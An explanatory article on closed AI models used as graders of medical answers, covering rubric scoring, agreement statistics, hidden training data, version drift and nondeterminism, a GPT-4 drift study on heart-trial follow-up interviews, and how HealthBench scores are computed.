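# Closed AI models as graders of medical answers: hidden training data, leaked test material and results that cannot be repeated

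## How a language model grades medical answers

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can answer medical questions and can also grade another system's answers. Researchers call this grading "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). They give a model, called the judge or grader, the question, the answer and some marking criteria, and treat the grade it returns as a measurement.

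The use of language models to grade medical answers is recent and has spread quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review from May, searched five databases and found 134 studies that used a model grader on clinical or health tasks. Seven dated from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. OpenAI's models served as graders in 90 of the 134 studies (67.2%), Google's in 35 and Anthropic's in 27, and many studies used more than one company's models. The most common single grader was GPT-4o, used in 34 studies, followed by GPT-4o-mini in 17 and GPT-4.1 in 11. In a smaller review from April, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), 36 of the 49 studies used GPT models as graders, and 27 of those 36 used no other family of grader.

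GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are closed models. People can use them only through their owner's service, and the owner keeps private the training data and the weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine what the model writes). Many published comparisons of medical AI therefore depend on a grader whose internals nobody outside one company can examine and which nobody else can keep a copy of.

### Why free text is hard to score

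A simple program can mark a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, but a reply to a worried patient has no such key because good replies can be worded in many ways. A reply with no false statements may still omit a crucial warning. The grader has to judge whether the reply is complete, fits the patient's situation and is safe to act on.

Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that an answer shares with an expert's text. They cost little to run, but they don't check whether the answer is correct. Deleting "not" from "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin" barely changes the overlap but makes the advice dangerous. Doctors would catch the difference at once, but their time is scarce and expensive, and a benchmark with thousands of answers from a dozen systems would take a lot of it.

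*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of graders for an AI dental-hygiene coach, gives the usual reasons for using models as graders: they cost less than people, work faster, and in early tests on general chat matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. It is harder to say how much money they save in medicine, because most studies report little about cost or running time, according to the May review by Li and colleagues.

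### One grading call

In an invented example, a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The system being tested replies that a single tablet is usually fine, that he should check with a pharmacist first, and that paracetamol is the gentler choice.

The researchers have already written a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. An answer earns 5 points for warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, 3 for sending the patient to a pharmacist or doctor and 2 for naming paracetamol as an alternative. It loses 6 points for stating that the combination is safe.

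A program then combines the question, the reply and one of the criteria into a single prompt. It adds an instruction such as "Decide whether the reply meets this criterion, explain briefly, and end with yes or no in a fixed format." The program sends the prompt to the grader, extracts the yes or no from the grader's output, and repeats the process for the next criterion.

Three of the verdicts are easy. The reply does not mention bleeding, it does send the patient to a pharmacist, and it does name paracetamol. The last verdict is awkward because it depends on whether "usually fine" amounts to stating that the combination is safe. If the grader's verdict is no, the reply earns 5 of the 10 available points and scores 0.5. If the verdict is yes, the total falls to −1 and the score to −0.1. The program repeats this for every question in the test, and the average score is the number in the results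 table.

Researchers make different choices at each step. Some ask for a mark from 1 to 5 instead of yes or no, some put a few marked examples in the prompt, and some have the grader write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In 18 of the 134 studies in the May review, researchers combined several judgments by majority vote or averaging. The wording of the prompt also affects the marks. Li and colleagues describe a medical-education grader called ExaminerGPT that marked leniently until its makers explicitly told it to be stricter. In 40% of the studies in the April review by Li and colleagues, researchers did not publish their prompts, so nobody can repeat those gradings exactly, even with the same model.

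In the warfarin example, the grader scores one answer on its own. In the April review, 42 of the 49 studies worked mainly this way. In another design, the grader compares two answers and picks the better one, which suits qualities that are hard to put on a scale, such as how clearly an answer explains something. This takes more grading, since ten systems need ten scores per question but 45 pairings. Because graders can favour an answer for its place in the order, careful researchers run each pair in both orders, which makes 90 comparisons.

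Graders can also check an answer against a reference, such as an expert's answer, a confirmed diagnosis or the patient's record. The grader then only has to recognise, for example, that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, rather than work out the diagnosis itself. One team in the May review used a grader to check the facts in 13,290 separate statements from summaries of hospital stays, and reached 89% agreement with experts. But a reference can be incomplete or out of date, and a grader that follows it will then mark down a better answer.

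### Measuring agreement with clinicians

To find out whether a grader can stand in for a doctor, researchers have both mark the same answers and compare the results. Suppose a physician and a grader each decide whether an answer meets a criterion, 100 times over:

| | Physician: met | Physician: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: met** | 80 | 10 |
| **Grader: not met** | 5 | 5 |

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which the two give the same verdict: 80 + 5 out of 100, or 85%.

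Cohen's kappa corrects that figure for chance agreement. The physician chose "met" 85 times and the grader 90 times. If both had given verdicts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed in (0.85 × 0.90) + (0.15 × 0.10) = 0.78 of cases. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

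F1 is calculated separately for each verdict from two fractions, precision and recall. For "not met", precision is the share of the grader's "not met" verdicts that the physician agrees with (5 of 10), and recall is the share of the physician's "not met" verdicts that the grader also marks "not met" (5 of 15). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which gives 0.40. The same calculation for "met" gives 0.91. Macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.66.

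The same table yields 85%, 0.32 and 0.66, so a paper that reports only the 85% makes the grader look much better than it should. A grader that returned "met" for everything would also agree with this physician 85% of the time, but its kappa would be 0 and it would miss every bad answer.

A milder example from practice is a study in the May review by Li and colleagues, which had 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. Across the 13 studies whose agreement rates they compared, agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies. These figures are respectable, but they come from a small part of the 134 studies. Graders do best where the rubric leaves little to interpret. In the April review, agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation and from 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning.

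Clinicians often disagree with each other. In one study in the May review, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The April review by Li and colleagues includes two larger comparisons. On MedHELM, a set of medical tests, the correlation between a panel of model graders and clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between one clinician and another. On HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, macro F1 between grader and physician fell in about the same range as between two physicians. Defenders of model graders reasonably argue that a model shouldn't have to agree with doctors more than doctors agree with each other. But when doctors agree so little, matching their level of agreement is weak evidence that the grader is right.

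### What the owner of a closed model keeps back

Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, can store them and run the same grader again in ten years. The model's maker may still keep the training data secret, as the maker of a closed model can.

OpenAI used to publish more about how it built its models. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the company's models, GPT-3 came with a large research paper, while the documentation for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the GPT-5 series is scattered across launch posts, model pages and system cards (the safety reports that accompany a release). The change came with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which described the training data only as publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from third parties. OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, its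 hardware, the computing power used, or how it had built the dataset and trained the model, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason.

In the same report, OpenAI admitted that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, had accidentally got into the training data, and it left that test out of its results. Only the owner of a closed model can check its training data directly, so outsiders who suspect that the model has seen a medical test have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

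European law has since made companies disclose a little more about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the Union to publish a summary of its training content. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. At first it had little effect. OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the requirement took effect with only a very brief description of its data, as the think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. By January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found five summaries to assess, none from a major provider.

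OpenAI now publishes summaries of its models' training data. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, covers a recent flagship model in seven pages. It puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), the highest range on the form, and names one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI also used unnamed private datasets, conversations from ChatGPT users who had not opted out, and synthetic text from its own earlier models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says readers will get a list of the top 10% of scraped domains, but OpenAI lists types of site instead, such as academic repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. A medical researcher could not tell from this whether a particular set of questions, or the rubric for marking them, was in the training data.

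*GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, grades these summaries from A+ to F. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Apertus, a Swiss model, gets an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The researchers could not find a summary for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. The tracker also lists none for GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, but OpenAI has until 2 August 2027 to publish those because both models went on sale before August 2025. According to OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act*, European customers can ask for other documentation, but this does not help a reader who wants to check a published result.

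Changes to the service are a separate worry. OpenAI offers dated versions of its models, called snapshots, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and tells customers that a snapshot keeps performance and behaviour consistent. It also accepts aliases, such as gpt-4.1, which it can point at a different snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* records such a change for the alias chat-latest in August 2026. These changes are not always easy to trace. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a user wrote that OpenAI had moved gpt-4o on from its May 2024 snapshot and had repointed some other aliases without notice. That is one user's account, but because an alias can move, a methods section that gives only the name "GPT-4o" does not identify the snapshot used.

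Even a fixed snapshot of a model can give different replies to the same request. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), a now-archived guide for programmers, explains that outputs vary by default. Setting a fixed "seed" makes the random choices in a reply mostly repeatable, and a "system fingerprint" identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and settings, which OpenAI said might change a few times a year. In the guide's demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 for the same short news item five times, with a fixed seed and the randomness setting at zero. The fingerprint stayed the same, but the five replies included four different versions. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, also warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match.

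Programmers can at least record a version name, but people who test the chat products that patients use may not be able to. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to study how consumer chatbots answer health questions and found that the models changed without any traceable version number. They point out that clinical trials have to specify the dose or the device version under study.

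### Repeatable and right

A grader is repeatable if it gives the same answers the same grades each time, and valid if its grades match what qualified clinicians would conclude. A grader that returns "met" for everything is perfectly repeatable but useless. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a less extreme case, a study in which two small graders, run locally, gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. A grader might also change its grade for "usually fine" from one run to the next and still, averaged over thousands of criteria, produce a score close to the doctors' score.

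Repeatability and validity fail for different reasons. Unannounced changes in a model's behaviour, known as drift, mainly harm repeatability, because two papers published a year apart can name the same grader but in effect apply different standards. Hidden training data mainly threatens validity. If a grader has learned the same medical error as the system it marks, it may pass that error every time, and rerunning the test will not reveal it. Downloading an open-weight grader and keeping it unchanged prevents drift but does not correct the shared error.

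Researchers also have to validate a grader separately for each task. In one study in the May review by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. Many teams do not check validity. Of the 49 studies in the April review by Li and colleagues, 13 involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. None of the 49 tested whether its grader's marks stayed the same over time.

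## GPT-4 judging the same patient interviews at three dates

*A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind. GPT-4 was given the same telephone interviews with heart patients in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025. It read each interview, followed written instructions and returned one of a few labels, which the team compared with the labels of trained staff. A grader's task has the same form, but the results bear only indirectly on the grading of medical answers because the texts were patient interviews, not answers written by an AI system.

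### The interviews and the human reference

The interviews come from China CT-FFR Study 3, a randomised trial of two ways to scan the hearts of people with suspected coronary artery disease. The trial enrolled 5,410 people at 17 hospitals, and staff telephoned them a year later to ask how they were. Three of the hospitals kept recordings. Shi and colleagues transcribed 1,046 of them with speech-recognition software and asked the models five questions about each call: whether the patient was the one speaking, had died, had been in hospital, had had surgery, and was taking medication. The models had to answer "yes", "no", "uncertain" or "not mentioned".

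To create the human reference, three people who had each conducted more than 300 follow-up interviews listened to the recordings, with two of them listening to each call. An expert panel settled the cases on which they disagreed or could not decide. Before the panel's review, the listeners had a kappa of 0.86 and disagreed on 8.1% of the labels, which is close agreement by the standards of this field.

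Shi and colleagues call this reference "silver" because it records what people said on the telephone, which may differ from what happened to them. The silver labels matched the findings of the trial's committee, which checked medical records, on every death but on only 56.4% of surgeries. This was partly because the committee was looking for one procedure, invasive coronary angiography, while the callers asked about "surgery" in case patients did not know the longer term. The study therefore measures whether GPT-4 understood a call as trained staff did, and a model that did so perfectly could still be wrong about what happened to the patient.

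The paper mainly presents Fu-LLM, a model the team built by further training the open-weight model Qwen2-7B on such calls. It includes GPT-4 for comparison. For the test over time, the team used the 321 recordings from one centre, Jinling Hospital in Nanjing, and a plain prompt with no worked examples.

### Results in date order

The table gives GPT-4's results against the silver labels, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Agreement covers all four labels. Sensitivity is the share of the staff's "yes" labels that GPT-4 matched, and specificity is the same share for "no" labels. Both measures combine the five questions.

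| | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | 87.5% (85.8–89.1) | 83.4% (81.6–85.2) | 87.3% (85.6–88.9) |
| **Sensitivity** | 96.1% (94.4–97.6) | 94.7% (92.7–96.7) | 91.7% (89.4–94.1) |
| **Specificity** | 90.8% (88.9–92.6) | 80.8% (78.1–83.4) | 97.5% (96.4–98.4) |

Agreement was about the same in September 2023 and April 2025, but GPT-4 had become less likely to answer "yes". It missed 3.9% of the "yes" cases at the first date and 8.3% at the last, while its errors on "no" cases fell from 9.2% to 2.5%. In January 2024, it got nearly one in five "no" cases wrong. All three measures differed significantly across the dates.

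The prompt affected GPT-4's agreement less than the month in which the model was run. Shi and colleagues tried three prompts on the full set of recordings, and agreement ranged from 86.0% to 87.6%.

Shi and colleagues identify the three GPT-4 versions only as "2023.09, 2024.01, 2025.04", although they give a full version date for GPT-4o and the other commercial models they tested. Readers cannot tell from these labels which snapshots were used, so another team could not rerun the January 2024 version even if OpenAI still offered it.

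The paper also reports no second run within the same month. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) recommends a null test, in which researchers sample an unchanged model twice to measure how much the results differ from noise alone. The confidence intervals in the table reflect variation in which interviews were sampled, not variation between runs. The small fall in sensitivity between the first two dates could easily be noise, but a ten-point fall in specificity followed by a rise of nearly 17 points is much harder to explain that way.

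Fu-LLM reached 94.7% agreement on the same recordings, and the team describes it as more robust over time than GPT-4. That is plausible because they hold the model's weights, but they report only one result for Fu-LLM rather than a result for each date.

### What the errors do to a reported rate

Suppose the trial's staff had relied on GPT-4's labels to count how many patients had been in hospital, and that the true figure was 20%. (Staff heard a "yes" to this question in 20.3% of the real calls.) GPT-4's "yes" labels would come from two groups, patients who had been in hospital and patients who had not but whom it mislabelled:

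apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

For September 2023 this is 0.961 × 0.20 + 0.092 × 0.80 = 0.266. In a group of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom had been in hospital, the three dates come out as follows:

| | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct "yes" labels** | 192 | 189 | 183 |
| **False "yes" labels** | 74 | 154 | 20 |
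| **Apparent rate** | 26.6% | 34.3% | 20.3% |

The same patients would seem to have gone to hospital about two-thirds more often if GPT-4 judged their interviews in January 2024 than if it judged them in April 2025. Almost all of the difference comes from specificity, the share of patients never in hospital whom GPT-4 classifies correctly. Four out of five patients in the example were never in hospital, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false cases.

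The April 2025 figure is nearly right, but partly by luck, because the 17 real cases GPT-4 misses and the 20 false ones it adds almost cancel. If the true rate were 50%, the same version would report 47%, and if it were 5%, it would report 7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. Its two kinds of error balance at only one true rate, which is (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]. For GPT-4 that rate was 78% in January 2024 and 23% in April 2025.

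The same arithmetic applies when a grader marks AI answers. If 20% of a chatbot's replies contained a dangerous error, a grader with these error rates would flag 34% of replies in one month and 20% in another. A chatbot marked in the first month would therefore look worse than an identical one marked in the second.

The example leaves out the "uncertain" and "not mentioned" labels, although staff marked 16.1% of the hospital answers "uncertain" and 8.3% "not mentioned", and nobody mentioned surgery in 31.0% of the calls. GPT-4's agreement in April 2025 was well below both its sensitivity and its specificity, so many of its disagreements with staff must have involved these two labels. The example also applies error rates pooled over five questions to a single question, whose own rates may differ. A full calculation would need a table for each question showing how often each of the four labels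 turned into each of the others. Lee and colleagues extend their method to more than two categories in an appendix.

### Working back to the true rate

If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can rearrange the formula and recover the true rate:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For January 2024 this gives (0.343 + 0.808 − 1) / (0.947 + 0.808 − 1) = 0.151 / 0.755 = 20%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and epidemiologists have used it since. Lee and colleagues recommend it for model graders.

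The correction works only with error rates for the version that did the marking. If a team carefully measured GPT-4's error rates in January 2024 and used them to correct labels from April 2025, it would calculate (0.203 + 0.808 − 1) / 0.755 and report that 1.5% of patients had been in hospital. The uncorrected 20.3% would be far closer to the truth. Correcting the January 2024 labels with error rates from September 2023 would give 28.9%.

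To measure the error rates, people have to label a sample of the same material, which takes much of the time the model was supposed to save. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity reports a rate of 30%, it takes about 200 human-labelled examples to narrow the confidence interval to less than ten percentage points. When the judge changes, someone has to repeat at least part of this work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites practitioners' guidance to rerun the evaluation on the same human-labelled data after each such change.

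*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, relied on small samples for this correction. The researchers estimated their judge's sensitivity from 70 human-labelled pairs of review comments and its specificity from 94, then applied both figures to 65,704 pairs, assuming the error rates were the same throughout. When the judge's apparent positive rate was below 3.2%, less than its false alarms alone should have produced, the formula gave a negative rate, which they set to zero. For GPT-4 in January 2024, the same would happen to any apparent rate below 19.2%.

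The corrected figure can also be too imprecise to use. In one comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the interval for the corrected difference between two conditions ran from −0.146 to +0.197, so the researchers could not tell which condition did better.

Defenders of model graders can reply that for most medical comparisons, the ranking matters more than the true rate. Kaplan argues that if a judge's biases are the same before and after a change in the model under test, they cancel in the comparison. The formula largely supports this. If GPT-4 had marked two groups in January 2024, one with a true rate of 20% and one with 30%, it would have reported 34.3% and 41.9%. Both figures are too high and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.6, but the groups are still in the right order.

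This holds only if the judge makes the same errors on both systems, and Fiedler found a case where it did not. He had the language model Mistral Large judge answers from two smaller models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam set. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates on both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Grading every system with the same snapshot in the same week therefore protects a ranking against drift, but not against a judge that grades one system's answers more accurately than another's.

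### Why the verdicts change

The most obvious cause is new weights. Companies build a model's abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, then adjust its behaviour with cheaper further training (fine-tuning), which they can repeat as often as they like. Each adjustment can unintentionally change the model's verdicts.

The owner may release the updated model as a new snapshot or point an existing alias at it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper on randomness in language models, lists unannounced updates under the same model name among the reasons outputs change. Kaplan cites a 2026 test in which Kirgis and colleagues examined ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

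The weights can also stay the same while the software around them changes. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has confirmed two such episodes. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. According to InfoQ (2025), the bugs were in request routing and code compilation, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, they affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 12 September, Anthropic was still updating the incident page on its status site, adding an older model, Opus 3, to the list of affected models (*Model output quality*, 2025). Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025).

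The second episode, in March and April 2026, affected Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, which one later evaluation linked to a 3% drop in performance. By 20 April it had undone or fixed all three. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (the API) were not affected, but a grader run inside the product might have changed three times in seven weeks. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems in its own tests. Outsiders with a few hundred graded answers would probably not have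 noticed them unless they were also rerunning a fixed set of test items. Both accounts come from one company, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such faults occur elsewhere.

Verdicts can also vary when nobody changes anything, as the replies did in OpenAI's demonstration with a fixed seed. A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token before choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same output.

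It often doesn't, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. A machine that kept only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still leave 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would round 100 + 0.8 to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs billions of these additions.

Rounding would not make answers vary if the chip always added numbers in the same order. On a commercial service the order changes, because the server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order. Willison quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified this as the main reason nearly all such services give varying answers, since the batch size changes with the load on the server. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be exactly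 repeatable for a given batch, but customers cannot choose which batch a request joins.

The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. These can be "yes" and "no" on a borderline criterion, such as whether "usually fine" amounts to calling a drug combination safe. The near-tie can also come earlier, at an unimportant word in the grader's explanation, and change the rest of the explanation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists model grading among the uses in which people wrongly assume that results at temperature 0 are repeatable.

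Estimates of the effect's size depend on what researchers count. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature 0, and the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. Those figures include changes of wording, most of which don't change a verdict. *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, a study in which GPT models ranked candidate genes for rare diseases, counted changes in whether the answer was right. Across 10,671 experiments, each run three times, correctness differed between repeats in 3.2% of cases. Accuracy on this task also changed little over ten months. The researchers ran 250 of the experiments in both August 2023 and June 2024, and accuracy was the same in 240.

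People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove the batch effect if they accept a slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with SGLang. Users of a closed model can remove the effect only if the owner offers that option.

### The 2023 study of GPT-4 and the reply to it

The debate about drift began in July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, when many users were complaining that the model had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on a range of tasks, including the US medical licensing exam.

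On the exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell modestly, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version had corrected some old mistakes and made more new ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, although 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of this change is due to chance. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion questions, 2.8% of the answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers differed.

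Chen and colleagues' result on following instructions matters more for grading. They asked GPT-4 to put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, much as a grading prompt asks for a verdict in a fixed format. The March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, mainly because the June version began the answer with a capital letter. A program that looked for the exact lower-case word would have found almost no verdicts. Formatting also affected GPT-4's computer code. The share of programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June version wrapped them in formatting marks. After the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, against 52% of the March ones.

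The headlines went to a different result, that GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime had fallen sharply between March and June. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number on the test in the first version of the paper was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that neither version of GPT-4 could really do the task, because the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They argued that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on a given prompt while its capability stays much the same.

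Chen and colleagues then revised the test to 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's reply. They had left out numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so many were even or ended in 5 and were easy to spot. The March version may have been good at the easy cases and guessed at the hard ones. Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 was improving or declining in general.

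The distinction doesn't help much when a model is used as a measuring instrument, because a grade is part of the model's behaviour. Even if GPT-4 could still have judged the January 2024 interviews well with a different prompt, that would not help a team that had kept its prompt fixed to make its results comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about research in general, and complained that OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months.

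Later evidence from medical exams points in the opposite direction. Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026), in *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, put 191 questions from the UK licensing exam to "GPT-4" on the ChatGPT website in June 2023 and again in December 2024. Its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with answer options and from 68.1% to 81.7% without them. (They report a p-value of 1.00 for the second gain, which must be a mistake, since a net change of 26 answers in 191 could not produce it.) They asked each question once, with web browsing switched on, and the website did not show which snapshot was answering. They attribute the gains to OpenAI's updates but accept that they cannot separate the effect of these from chance or other changes. A researcher who knows only that a model has been updated therefore cannot predict whether its results have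 improved or worsened.

### Pooling studies of "GPT-4"

The same uncertainty affects meta-analyses, which average the results of separate studies. In October 2026 the journal JMIR AI published an exchange about a meta-analysis by Leung, Johnson and McRae on language models in mental health care. Their meta-analysis pooled four studies under the name GPT-4 and four under GPT-3.5.

Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, objected that "GPT-4" referred to more than one model version during the period the review covered. OpenAI had released at least three snapshots under that name by the end of 2023, and then GPT-4o. Studies that mentioned only "ChatGPT" were even harder to match to a specific model. Zhang argued that the pooled GPT-4 figure matched no system a clinician could use, and that the abstract should have said the review had not formally tested GPT-4's apparent advantage over GPT-3.5.

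Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors' Reply*, corrected Zhang's claim that the review recorded only each model's name and type. An appendix listed versions and test dates wherever the original studies gave them. They largely agreed with Zhang's main point, writing that the pooled figure was an average over several related models and that GPT-4's higher sensitivity described the data but was not evidence that GPT-4 was better. They added that medical reviews routinely combine slightly different treatments, and that differences in prompts, patients and tasks, as well as in model version, might explain why the results varied.

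That defence is reasonable if the aim is to learn how models of this kind have tended to perform, but not if someone applies the average to a particular version. GPT-4's specificity in the heart-trial interviews averaged 89.7% across the three dates, and it was at least a percentage point away from that on every date. If the trial's staff had used the three-date averages for sensitivity and specificity to correct the April 2025 labels, they would have estimated a true rate of 20% as 12%.

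Both sides of the exchange want researchers to follow TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for medical studies of language models, which asks for the model's name, version and snapshot date. Shi and colleagues give a month and year for GPT-4, which does not meet that requirement.

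## HealthBench scores under different grader models

Researchers can also change the grading standard deliberately by switching graders. Several teams have done this with HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote for grading the replies. OpenAI's standard grader is the GPT-4.1 snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14.

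### The test and its grading prompt

Farrow, Li and colleagues report in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) that the conversations and rubrics came from 262 physicians in 60 countries, working in 49 languages. The conversations are synthetic, so they contain no real patients' data. In one, a user demands a direct answer on whether it is safe to stop taking an anxiety medicine that day, but remembers only that its name starts with C. Most conversations have about 11 criteria, some shared across many conversations and others specific to one. Many teams use only HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations on which models do badly.

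OpenAI created HealthBench, supplies its grader and tests its own models on it. Anthropic and Meta also report HealthBench results for their models, according to *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a Boston hospital study that picked out the benchmark's 610 conversations about mental health. Physicians wrote the grading criteria, so the grader's preferences affect the score less than if it simply gave a mark out of ten, but the grader still decides whether a reply meets each criterion.

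Flathers and colleagues reprint the grading prompt in full. As in the warfarin example, the grader judges one criterion at a time, and here it answers "true" or "false". If a criterion has several parts, the reply must satisfy all of them, but examples after "such as" or "including" are optional. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points. For these, the grader must return "true" if the reply has the fault and "false" if it doesn't. The prompt includes two worked examples of this rule, presumably because a grader can easily get it backwards.

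### From verdicts to a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and never 0. The score for one reply is:

score = (points of all criteria met, positive and negative) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a temperature of 38.6°C and asks what to do. The reply calls the fever nothing to worry about, suggests keeping the baby comfortable, mentions that the dose of paracetamol depends on age, and lists some warning signs. A physician and a grader then mark it against an invented rubric:

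| Criterion | Points | Physician | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care | 10 | not met | not met |
| Asks how old the baby is | 8 | not met | **met** |
| Lists warning signs, such as a rash or unusual drowsiness | 7 | met | met |
| Warns against giving aspirin | 7 | not met | not met |
| Explains how to prevent dehydration | 5 | not met | **met** |
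| Uses plain language | 3 | met | met |
| Says that the fever is nothing to worry about | −6 | met | met |
| Recommends a cold bath | −4 | not met | not met |

The positive points add up to 40. By the physician's verdicts, the reply earns 7 + 3 − 6 = 4 points and scores 0.10. The grader took the remark about dosage as a question about age and "comfortable" as advice on fluids, so it awarded 17 points, for a score of 0.43. Two lenient verdicts out of eight quadrupled the score. A wrong "met" on a negative criterion lowers the score. If the grader's only mistake had been to find a cold bath in the reply, the score would have fallen to 0.

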